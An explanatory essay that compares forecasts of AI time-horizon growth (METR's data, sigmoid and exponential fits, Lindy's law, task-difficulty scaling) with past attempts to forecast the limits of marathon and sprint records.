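The two curves take about seven periods to differ by a factor of two, which is the usual error in a time horizon. By then the lower curve has passed half its ceiling. Many measurements together can detect a smaller difference than one can, but the early ones contain almost no information about *K*. Statisticians who fit limits to athletic records face the same difficulty.

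METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown in the growth of the horizon, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason is stronger, because the lack of a slowdown counts only against a ceiling just above the current values. The data would look much the same if the ceiling were ten or a hundred times higher than those values.

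### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 models that were the best available when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put this point far in the future.

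Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for a coming slowdown. They treated a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers add by further training:

*h* = γ<sub>1</sub> × *b*(*d*) × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × *r*(*d*))

The base capability *b* and the reasoning capability *r* are both sigmoid functions of the release date *d*. For models without reasoning, *r* is zero. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. According to this fit, reasoning began to improve quickly just as base models slowed down, and overall growth continued.

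A theorem in the paper describes a simplified version with *k* technologies, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance α of at least 2:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α)

Long before its inflection point, each sigmoid grows roughly like *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, so the product grows like *e*<sup>*kx*</sup>. Between the first inflection point and the last, the product is approximately

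*f*(*x*) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (*k* − *x*/α)<sup>2</sup>)

The growth rate in this middle stretch is about *k* − *x*/α, so it falls by one each time another technology levels off. After the last inflection point, *f* stays between 1/4 and 1. With three technologies, the growth rate would fall from about 3 to 2, then to 1, and then towards 0.

The theorem shows that growth from a series of separate advances can look roughly exponential for a long time and then stop. But the plateau follows from the assumption that there are only *k* technologies. If researchers keep inventing new ones, growth may not level off. In the simplified version, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's trend has sped up since 2024. The fitted model can produce such an acceleration because it adds reasoning partway through.

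To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
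| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours the single sigmoid, because only that curve was fitted to minimize squared error in minutes. METR's fit minimizes the error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models maximize the likelihood of the results on individual tasks. The bottom row shows how much the choice of fitting target matters. The model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ<sub>2</sub> is near zero, so it could have matched METR's error, but its error was more than eight times as large.

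Measuring errors in minutes also gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. If a curve is 10% too low, the squared error is 256 for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes, but only 0.01 for a model with a horizon of one minute. A curve could put GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, at a full minute and the squared error would be less than 1. The sigmoid therefore fits the last few models closely, and the first years of the trend have almost no effect on it.

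All five errors come from the same models that Ge and colleagues used to fit the curves. They acknowledge this, and also that the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways. They write that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. But their conclusion goes further and describes the increase as plateauing or possibly linear.

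### What METR measured next

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The single sigmoid's ceiling must therefore have been roughly three to four and a half hours.

Later values are not directly comparable with this one because METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and found that the new values mostly lay within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's horizon is about three hours on the new tasks, roughly a third longer than before. If the sigmoid's ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes about four to six hours.

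The next table compares METR's estimates with two exponentials that start from GPT-5's value on the same set of tasks. One doubles every seven months, as in the 2025 study, and the other every four months, close to the rate since 2024.

| Model and release | Tasks | METR's estimate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Original | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
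| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.1 | 16 hours or more | 6.6 hours | 12 hours |

Opus 4.5 was already at or above the sigmoid's ceiling on the original tasks. METR published that estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the paper, which doesn't include it. The estimate is weak evidence on its own, since its confidence interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 also overlaps the adjusted ceiling. But all three estimates are high, and Mythos Preview's is at least two and a half times the adjusted ceiling, so the fitted ceiling was almost certainly too low.

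The seven-month exponential was also too low. Ge and colleagues' two-part model gave nearly the same projection as METR's exponential until July 2026, so the later AI models exceeded that projection too. The estimates are closer to four-month doubling, although GPT-5 is only one possible starting point and the errors are large. The new values are therefore evidence against a plateau in 2025, but they don't show that anyone had found the right curve.

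### Successive technologies and the airspeed record

In May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepted that every exponential must eventually level off, but objected that people often predict the leveling off will start just when they are looking at the curve.

Alexander gave two other examples of the mistake. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline in birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that installations of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. These examples show that forecasters can make the same error for years, but not how often predictions of a plateau fail, because he chose cases in which they had failed. Some growth does level off, as when processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s after rising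 for decades.

Alexander also discussed the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. Engineers improved each type of engine until it approached its limits, and then a better type replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. He attributed the plateau partly to the limits of the last technology and partly to a lack of economic and political will to develop another.

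This plateau, like the one in passenger aircraft speeds, is below what is possible. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane launched from beneath a bomber, had already flown about twice as fast in 1967. Someone who studied turbojets in 1950 might have estimated their top speed correctly and still forecast the record badly, because the record also depended on which engines came next and who would pay for them.

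Alexander agrees with Ge and colleagues that progress can consist of several technologies that level off one after another, but they disagree about what to expect when nobody can see the next one. Ge and colleagues assume that growth will end unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Alexander points out that researchers have kept finding such breakthroughs, and thinks anyone who predicts an early end should explain why researchers will stop finding them.

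### Will a trend last as long again?

For people without such an explanation, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a process continues on average for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of scaling from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old. He calculates a 22% chance that it will end within another two years.

The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not extremely rare. If a trend has already lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is

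P = (*t* / (*t* + *s*))<sup>*a*</sup>

Alexander's figure requires an exponent *a* of 1. With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, the chance of surviving is then 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%.

The same number follows from assuming we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend is seven years old, so it will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years. In that case more than 7/9 of its life has already passed, which has a probability of 2/9.

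With an exponent of 1, the mean remaining life is infinite because very long lifetimes are rare but not rare enough: the chance of lasting another 700 years is about 1%, and the chance of lasting another 7,000 is 0.1%. "On average" must therefore refer to the median, which is seven years, because 7/(7 + 7) is one half. An exponent of 2 would make the mean remaining life seven years, but the chance of an end within two years would rise to 40%.

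The result also depends on when the trend began. A 2017 start, which Alexander mentions as another possibility, lowers the chance to 18%. Starting from the first reasoning model in September 2024, 20 months before his essay, raises it to 55%. This last date is reasonable if growth since then depends on a new technology, but the rule gives no way to choose among the three dates.

The lifetimes of trends may also not follow a Pareto distribution, in which the risk of ending in any given year falls as a trend gets older. That pattern suits a book that has stayed in print for a century, but not a person, whose risk of dying rises with age. Exponential growth in AI depends on inputs that could soon become scarce, so its risk of ending is more likely to rise over time, as a person's does, unless developers keep finding substitutes.

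The rule's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking whether a trend will last once it has become conspicuous, which may tend to happen late in its life. Alexander offers the rule only as a default for complete ignorance, and says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Forecasters who know something about the inputs have better evidence. The rule is mainly useful for answering confident claims that the trend must end soon, when the only evidence is that it can't last forever.

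### Testing curves on later data

Fit to past data is often not enough to choose between growth curves. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curve shapes to the results on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, using a single statistical model for all the tasks and AI systems. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different forecasts of when an AI system would have a 50% chance of completing a one-month task.

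| Shape of growth | A 50% horizon of one month |
|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 |
| Levelling off | Almost never |

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss had left out the models from before 2024, and expected the earlier data to favour an exponential or slightly faster curve. Moss added those models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. Whether a forecaster predicts a month-long horizon in two years or none at all therefore depends largely on what they believed beforehand.

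A better test is to fit each curve to early data and see how well it predicts what came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, recorded the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the procedure.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine an exact growth rate.

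The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. The researchers suggest that developers have not used much RL to train models for these conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to detect a change.

This study provides good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, but it can't settle the dispute about ceilings. None of the eight curves levels off, so the researchers compared only different kinds of continued growth. The pair of lines also fits Ge and colleagues' explanation. If reasoning is a new technology that follows a sigmoid, the steep middle of its curve would look like a second, steeper line until it began to flatten.

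An essay on METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, makes a forecast that later data can test more directly, because it specifies both a cause and a period. The essay puts recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable part of total compute.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

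Even a clear bend in the curve would be hard to interpret, because its shape depends on the scale used. A logistic curve measured in minutes speeds up until its inflection point, but on a logarithmic scale the same curve slows down from the start and has no inflection point. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore depends on measuring in minutes, though a stretch with no change would look flat on either scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each additional unit means an equal improvement. Without one, he thinks, a curve can't establish that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall.

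Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data, and found that difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs to improve only a little to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as the same size.

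Their new curves beat the standard ones on all 12 measures of how well they predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. The estimates changed most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their estimates for the strongest models hardly changed, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted an estimate of each model's ability instead of its horizon and rescaled it, the chart looked almost identical to METR's, so the flat stretch does not explain the overall trend.

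It does matter for forecasts beyond the tasks in the data, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way for longer tasks. If it rises more steeply, the time horizon could grow more slowly even while models improve as fast as before, so a plateau on METR's chart might come from the tasks and not from the models. If difficulty levels off again for a stretch, the horizon could jump after a modest improvement in the models.

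Longer tasks are also harder to time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid completion times from people. In the discussion of Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had valid completion times. He recalled that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

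### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are estimates. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

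Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by then, though its forecast runs until the end of 2027. A working week is about ten times the ceiling of the sigmoid fitted in February. That ratio is only approximate because the tasks have changed again, but the fitted ceiling could be right only if the change of tasks accounted for nearly all of the tenfold gap.

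The results were much weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is hard to apply to such tasks. These results come from a single date, so they show a gap between the two kinds of work but not whether it is closing.

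Benchmark results also still far exceed performance on everyday technical work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, updates his comparison with OpenAI's own research tasks and adds data from Google. By his count, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, close to the earlier figure, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he estimates from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend suggests.

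Part of that difference may come from how people choose tasks. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers who trust a better model may give it harder and vaguer work of the same length. The success rate on that work could then stay flat while the model improves. Separating the two effects would require giving successive models the same sample of real tasks.

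## How well have limits on human physical performance been forecast?

Physiologists and statisticians have tried for about a century to forecast the limits of trained performance in athletics. They have unusually good data because athletes have raced over the same distances for generations and officials have kept the times. In the 1920s the physiologist A. V. Hill called these records "a vast store of accurate information, hitherto almost unexploited", as quoted in *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?*, a 2017 review.

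Some forecasters estimate a limit from measurements of the body, such as how much oxygen a runner can use. Others fit a curve to past records and take the level where it flattens as the limit. The men's marathon (42.195 km) is a hard test of both methods because the record has fallen so far. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) reports that Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, beating the old record by 65 seconds, and that the time was ratified in July. The record still stood in November, according to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026).

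### Joyner's ideal marathon runner

In 1991 the record was 2:06:50. Joyner (1991), in *Modeling*, asked how fast a runner could go who combined the best values that physiologists had measured in different people. His model has three factors:

marathon speed = maximal oxygen uptake × fraction sustained × running economy

Maximal oxygen uptake is the most oxygen a person can use, measured in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. Nobody can run at that level for two hours, and the fraction of it a runner can sustain depends on the lactate threshold, the effort above which lactate builds up in the blood. Running economy is the speed a runner gets from a given amount of oxygen.

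Joyner used low, average and high values for each factor. These were 70, 77 and 84 for oxygen uptake, and 75%, 80% and 85% for the fraction. He estimated economy from a treadmill study of 12 runners, using separate straight lines for the two most economical runners, the two least economical and the whole group.

The ideal runner sustains 85% of 84, or 71.4 millilitres. On the line for the most economical runners, this gives

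speed = 0.2936 × 71.4 + 2.6481 = 23.61 km/h

Joyner then reduced the runner's estimated speed by about 10%. Air resistance, which is missing on a treadmill, accounts for 7 to 8 percentage points, and the gradual rise in oxygen use over two hours accounts for the rest. Dividing the original speed by 1.1 gives 21.46 km/h, or a marathon time of 1:57:58.

| Maximal oxygen uptake | Fraction sustained | Economy | Marathon time |
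|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75% | Low | 2:55:49 |
| 77 | 80% | Average | 2:24:10 |
| 84 | 85% | Average | 2:05:46 |
| 84 | 80% | High | 2:04:24 |
| 84 | 85% | High | 1:57:58 |

Only the last three of Joyner's 27 combinations beat the record at the time. He concluded that either runners could go much faster than they had, or physiologists had misunderstood what limits them. In Sports Illustrated's *What it will take to run a sub-two-hour marathon* (2016), he said he had meant the paper as a thought exercise to find gaps in knowledge, not really as a prediction.

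The 1:57:58 estimate is also not a strict limit, since the inputs could be higher. Joyner mentioned occasional reports of oxygen uptakes above 84 and of elite runners who sustain about 90% of their maximum. Replacing 85% with 90% in his equation gives a time of about 1:52.

On the other hand, even 1:57:58 might have been out of reach. The treadmill study stopped at 17.7 km/h, so Joyner extended its line by a third, with only a few unpublished measurements to support the extension. The three factors might also conflict. In one group of elite athletes, specialists in shorter races had higher oxygen uptakes than marathon runners (about 79 against 74), but the marathon runners used less oxygen at the same speed.

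Later measurements suggest that real runners who approach two hours have a lower maximal oxygen uptake than Joyner's ideal runner but use less oxygen per kilometre. *Themes and trends in marathon performance research* cites a 2021 study of elite runners at 21.1 km/h, almost exactly two-hour pace. Their maximal uptake averaged 71 millilitres per kilogram per minute, and they needed 191 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram for each kilometre, compared with about 200 for Joyner's ideal runner after the 10% correction. A runner with these average values would have to sustain 95% of maximal uptake to hold the pace, so anyone who runs two hours must be better than average on at least one of the factors.

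The largest test of the model is less informative than it looks, because its method almost guaranteed close agreement. Mougin, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *35 Years of Joyner's Endurance Performance Model*, tested 495 runners and 393 cyclists, from recreational to world class. The three factors together explained 94 to 99% of the differences in speed or power at the lactate threshold and at a second, higher threshold. But the researchers calculated economy from the oxygen each person used at the lactate threshold, so multiplying the factors together simply gives back the speed at that threshold.

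In their more detailed results, maximal oxygen uptake accounted for 65 to 76% of the explained differences, economy for 20 to 24%, and the sustainable fraction for little. *Factors Influencing Running Performance During a Marathon*, a 2022 review, considers economy the better predictor among elite runners, who all have high oxygen uptakes. Physiologists have also proposed a fourth factor, which *Physiological Resilience* describes as resistance to fatigue over a long race. Two runners with the same laboratory values when fresh may differ a lot after 30 kilometres.

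### What limits a sprinter

Oxygen supply matters little in a race that lasts ten seconds. The biomechanist Peter Weyand has instead studied how hard and how quickly a runner can push against the ground.

Over a complete step, a runner's average upward push must equal body weight, or the runner would sink or rise. But the foot touches the ground for only part of the step, so the push during contact has to be larger. This leads to a simple formula:

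*v* = *L* × *F* × *f*

Here *v* is the speed, *L* is the distance the body travels while one foot is on the ground, *F* is the average upward force during contact in multiples of body weight, and *f* is the number of steps per second. With *L* = 1.1 metres, *F* = 2.5 and *f* = 4.4, the speed is 12.1 metres per second, close to the top speed of Usain Bolt, the 100-metre record holder.

If a runner could push 10% harder and take as many steps, their speed would rise by 10%. However, a harder push keeps the runner in the air for longer, so they take fewer steps. Popular Science's *FYI* (2013) reports Weyand's view that the best balance between pushing harder and taking more steps varies with a runner's size, leg length and speed.

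In 2010 Weyand and colleagues reported that people hopping on one leg at top speed push on the ground at least 30% harder than they do when sprinting. So a sprinter's leg is strong enough to go faster, but the foot touches the ground for only about a tenth of a second, which is too short to develop the full force. Bends make the problem worse because the leg must also push sideways. *Greyhounds and humans going round the bend* (2005) reports that sprinters in 200-metre races slowed on bends and kept each foot on the ground for longer, a limitation greyhounds did not have.

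This research explains what a faster sprinter would have to do differently, but it doesn't give a best possible time. Weyand was reluctant to give one, but he thought a 100-metre time in the low nine seconds was definitely possible, and he didn't rule out nine seconds.

### Fitting a line or a curve to past results

The simplest statistical forecast is a straight line. In 2004 Tatem and colleagues fitted one to the men's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and another to the women's. According to The Conversation's *Can the ultimate 100 m time be predicted*, they forecast winning times for 2008 of 9.73 ± 0.14 seconds for men and 10.57 ± 0.2 seconds for women. The women's line falls more steeply, and they calculated that it would cross the men's at the 2156 Olympics, with winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 seconds for men.

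| Olympic Games | Men, forecast | Men, actual | Women, forecast | Women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.73 | 9.69 | 10.57 | 10.78 |
| 2024 | 9.55 | 9.79 | 10.30 | 10.72 |
| 2156 | 8.10 | – | 8.08 | – |

The men's forecast for 2008 was good, and the women's result fell at the edge of its forecast range. By 2024, both straight lines predicted times that were clearly too fast. If the women's line continued, the winning time would reach zero in about 2636, so a straight line can't be right in the long run even if it works for a few years.

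A curve that levels off avoids this absurdity. Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, collected 3,263 world records in 147 Olympic events from 1896 to 2007, in athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting. They divided each event's history into periods and fitted the following curve to each:

*R*(*t*) = *b* + Δ × e<sup>−*at*</sup>

*R* is the record and *b* is its asymptote. Δ sets how far the record starts from the asymptote, and *a* sets how quickly that gap shrinks. Time *t* runs from 0 at the start of a period to 1 at the end. A new period begins when the pace of improvement changes, for example after a change in rules or technique.

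On average, records had reached 99% of their asymptotes by 2007. Berthelot's group predicted that half of all records would come within 0.05% of their asymptotes by 2027, a margin of about four seconds in a marathon. The group concluded that humans would reach their physiological limits within a generation.

The curves fit the past well, but Berthelot's group constructed them in a way that makes records look close to their limits. The average value of *a* was 3, at which a record has covered 95% of the distance to its asymptote by the end of the period, since e<sup>−3</sup> is 0.05. Records also looked close to their limits at the end of earlier periods, but new periods followed. A typical event went through two or three periods in 111 years, each lasting about 26 years. The forecast uses only the last period and assumes that no new one will begin. Berthelot and colleagues stated this condition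 ("present conditions prevailing"), but their conclusion about human physiology goes well beyond it.

### Estimating a limit from the best performances

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. For the best speed in a large group of runners, it gives the chance that the speed is at most *x* as

*G*(*x*) = exp(−(1 + γ(*x* − μ)/σ)<sup>−1/γ</sup>)

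The constants μ and σ describe where the best speeds lie and how widely they spread. The shape constant γ determines whether speeds have an upper limit. If γ is negative, the limit is μ − σ/γ, and if γ is zero or positive, there is none.

Suppose μ is 10 metres per second over 100 metres and σ is 0.1. With γ = −0.25, the highest possible speed is 10.4 metres per second, or a time of 9.62 seconds. With γ = −0.1, it is 11 metres per second, or 9.09 seconds. A small error in γ therefore changes the limit a lot, and the estimate of γ depends on a few exceptional athletes.

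In *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2008), the statisticians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus applied this method to 14 athletics events, using one personal best per athlete. They estimated limits of 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres, 2:04:06 for the men's marathon and 2:06:35 for the women's. They meant these limits to apply only under the conditions of the time.

In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the biologist Mark Denny analysed the fastest performance of each year in major greyhound and thoroughbred races and in human races from 100 metres to the marathon. He used three statistical models, including extreme-value theory for speeds that had stopped rising and an S-shaped curve for those still rising. He found that each group had a definable limit and that current records were approaching it. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby, for example,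 had hardly improved since the 1950s.

Denny put the limit for the men's 100 metres at 9.48 seconds. A correction in *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s* gives 10.39 seconds for women. He put the limit for the women's marathon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, only seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's record of 2:15:25. The same article suggests that women marathon runners might be the first to test his predictions.

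### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

The next table compares each limit with the official record. It includes an estimate by Kuper and Sterken, who fitted 100-metre records with a curve that levels off.

| Forecast | Event | Predicted limit | Official record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyner | Men's marathon | 1:57:58 | 1:59:30 | Not reached |
| Einmahl and Magnus | Men's marathon | 2:04:06 | 1:59:30 | Beaten by 4 min 36 s |
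| Einmahl and Magnus | Women's marathon | 2:06:35 | 2:09:56 | Not reached |
| Denny | Women's marathon | About 2:15 | 2:09:56 | Beaten by about 5 min |
| Kuper and Sterken | Men's 100 m | 9.55 s | 9.58 s | Not reached |
| Denny | Men's 100 m | 9.48 s | 9.58 s | Not reached |
| Einmahl and Magnus | Men's 100 m | 9.29 s | 9.58 s | Not reached |
| Denny | Women's 100 m | 10.39 s | 10.49 s | Not reached |

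The men's and women's sprint records date from 2009 and 1988, and no record in World Athletics' ratification notices from June to November 2026 replaces them. None of the forecast limits for 100 metres has therefore been broken, but this is weak evidence that any of them is correct. The men's limits range from 9.29 to 9.55 seconds, and at most one can be the true limit. A forecaster can also make a limit unlikely to be broken by setting it far enough below the current record.

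Haile Gebrselassie beat Einmahl and Magnus's statistical limit for the marathon by seven seconds in September 2008, the year they published it. Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00* reports that Liu and Schutz used a curve to predict in 1998 that the best time would be 2:02:39 in 2050, but Eliud Kipchoge ran a minute faster in 2018. The article also presents newer models from when the record was about three and a half minutes over two hours, which it was between 2011 and 2014. They put the first two-hour marathon at least 17 years away, so about 2028 at the earliest.

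Berthelot's forecast is harder to score because it covers 125 events and its target year has not ended. The uncertainty range for that year runs from 2002 to 2120, so hardly any result could contradict it. Berthelot's group said the women's 100 metres and men's high jump records might never fall, and neither has. But the men's marathon record has improved by 4% since 2007, and the pole vault record by almost 3%, to 6.31 metres. The average record was at 99% of its asymptote in 2007. If the marathon record had been too, its limit would have been about 2:03:11, which has since been beaten.

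Joyner's estimate has held up best. In 1991 the record was almost 9 minutes slower than his estimate. Runners have since closed 7 minutes 20 seconds of that gap, and the record is now within 1.3% of his figure. He showed that a certain performance might be possible given what bodies can do, whereas the curves estimated a limit that nobody would ever pass. A limit calculated from components can lie far beyond the current record, but a curve fitted to records usually ends close to the last one, especially if progress has recently been slow.

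### What moved the records without changing the body

Shoes are probably the main reason recent marathon records fell so fast. In *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women*, Emig and Adam (2024) found that running records stagnated for two decades before endurance improved again, and they think technology probably contributed to the improvement. In 2018, Hoogkamer and colleagues found that runners used about 4% less energy on average in a prototype shoe with a thick, springy foam sole and a stiff carbon plate than in established racing shoes.

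Joyner's equation gives a rough estimate of how much such a saving changes a runner's time. If Sawe's shoes reduced his oxygen use by 4%, he would have run about 2:03:53 without them. Joyner's ideal runner would improve from 1:57:58 to about 1:53:44 in the new shoes. When both runners wear the same kind of shoes, the record is still about six minutes slower than Joyner's limit, so the close match in the table is partly a coincidence. These times are only illustrations, because the saving varies between runners and may be smaller at record speed.

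The new shoes don't explain every failed forecast, though. By 2014, before runners had them, the men's marathon record was already 2:02:57, more than a minute faster than Einmahl and Magnus's limit.

A small improvement in running economy has a large effect because it applies to every kilometre. *A minimal power model for human running performance* calculated in 2018 that a man could break two hours in the marathon if the record holder's long-distance endurance rose by another 16%, which the researchers considered unrealistic in the near future. An improvement of about 1% in running economy would have the same effect, and they considered that feasible.

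Pacemakers help by setting an even speed and reducing a runner's air resistance. In 2019 Kipchoge ran 1:59:40 in Vienna behind rotating groups drawn from 41 pacemakers. A car projected the target pace onto the road, and helpers handed him drinks from a bicycle. World Athletics did not count the time. It was two minutes faster than his official record from the year before, though his shoes had also changed.

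Male pacemakers affect the women's record in the same way. Tigst Assefa ran 2:11:53 in a mixed race in 2023, but the record for women-only races, which she set in London in 2026, is 2:15:41. Women have therefore beaten Denny's limit of about 2:15 only in mixed races.

Favorable conditions could also let a sprinter beat some of the predicted limits. *How Fast Can a Human Run?* cites a calculation by the mathematician John Barrow that Bolt could have run 9.45 seconds instead of 9.58, without any more effort, if he had reacted faster to the gun and had the strongest tailwind the rules allow and the thinner air of a high-altitude track. That time would beat both Denny's limit and Kuper and Sterken's.

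Drugs distort the performance curves in two ways. Progress looks faster while drug use spreads, and once testing improves, clean athletes may be unable to match the old records, which then look like a natural limit. *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement* examined the ten best performers of each year in athletics and swimming and found that results stagnated after 1988. Stricter testing may explain part of that plateau. Officials can't fully correct the data either. Ruth Chepngetich's marathon record of 2:09:56 still counts despite her 2025 doping ban, because she set it before her positive test. World Athletics did remove Rhonex Kipruto's 10-kilometre record of 26:24 after disqualifying him, which made the official record seven seconds slower.

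A larger pool of athletes also improves records, even if average ability stays the same. If talent follows a bell curve, the best person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, the best in a million about 4.8 and the best in a billion about 6.0. Each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before. This fits Berthelot and colleagues' finding that records became rarer after 1971, even though the number of competitors at the summer Olympics grew from 240 in 1896 to 11,100 in 2004.

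The pool of runners is still far from complete. Berry and Gladden (2025), in *Skinny (lower) legs run fast marathons*, calculate that Kenya, with 0.7% of the world's population, has produced about a third of the top-five men's times at distances from 800 metres to the marathon. Biology may explain some of this, but much also depends on where people take up running. Joyner considered the possibility that, for each of his three factors, only one person in a thousand has an ideal value. If the factors are independent, one person in a billion has ideal values for all three. That is about eight people alive today, most of whom have probably never run a marathon.

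### How much room do genes leave?

In *We Are Nowhere Close to the Limits of Athletic Performance* (2016), the physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-screening company, argues that the best possible athlete would be far better than any champion so far. He says athletic ability depends on a great many genetic variants, most with small effects. Each person inherits a random mixture, so even a champion lacks many of the favourable ones.

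A simplified example shows how far the best living runner could fall short of the best possible one. Suppose 1,000 genetic variants affect running speed equally, and each person has an even chance of inheriting the favourable version of each. The average person has 500 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. The best of eight billion people would have roughly 600, about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Someone with all 1,000 would be more than 31 standard deviations above average, which would practically never happen by chance. Records could therefore level off at the speed of someone with about 600 favourable versions because the population is finite, even though much faster runners are genetically possible.

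Racehorses seem to contradict this. Breeders have selected thoroughbreds for speed since the 1700s, yet the winners of several famous races stopped getting faster decades ago. Denny told Popular Science that trying to breed faster animals is "not working" and he sees no reason humans should be different.

But thoroughbreds are a poor test of what a whole species could do. The Week's *Royal Ascot 2024* (2024) reports that about 95% of them trace their ancestry to a single stallion, so breeders have had little genetic variety to draw on. Denny has acknowledged that breeding with other kinds of horses might produce faster ones. The plateau is also not universal, since Statistics Views' *The Rise, Fall and Rise of English Triple Crown Racing Speeds* found that winners of the main English races had been getting faster again while their American counterparts were getting slower.

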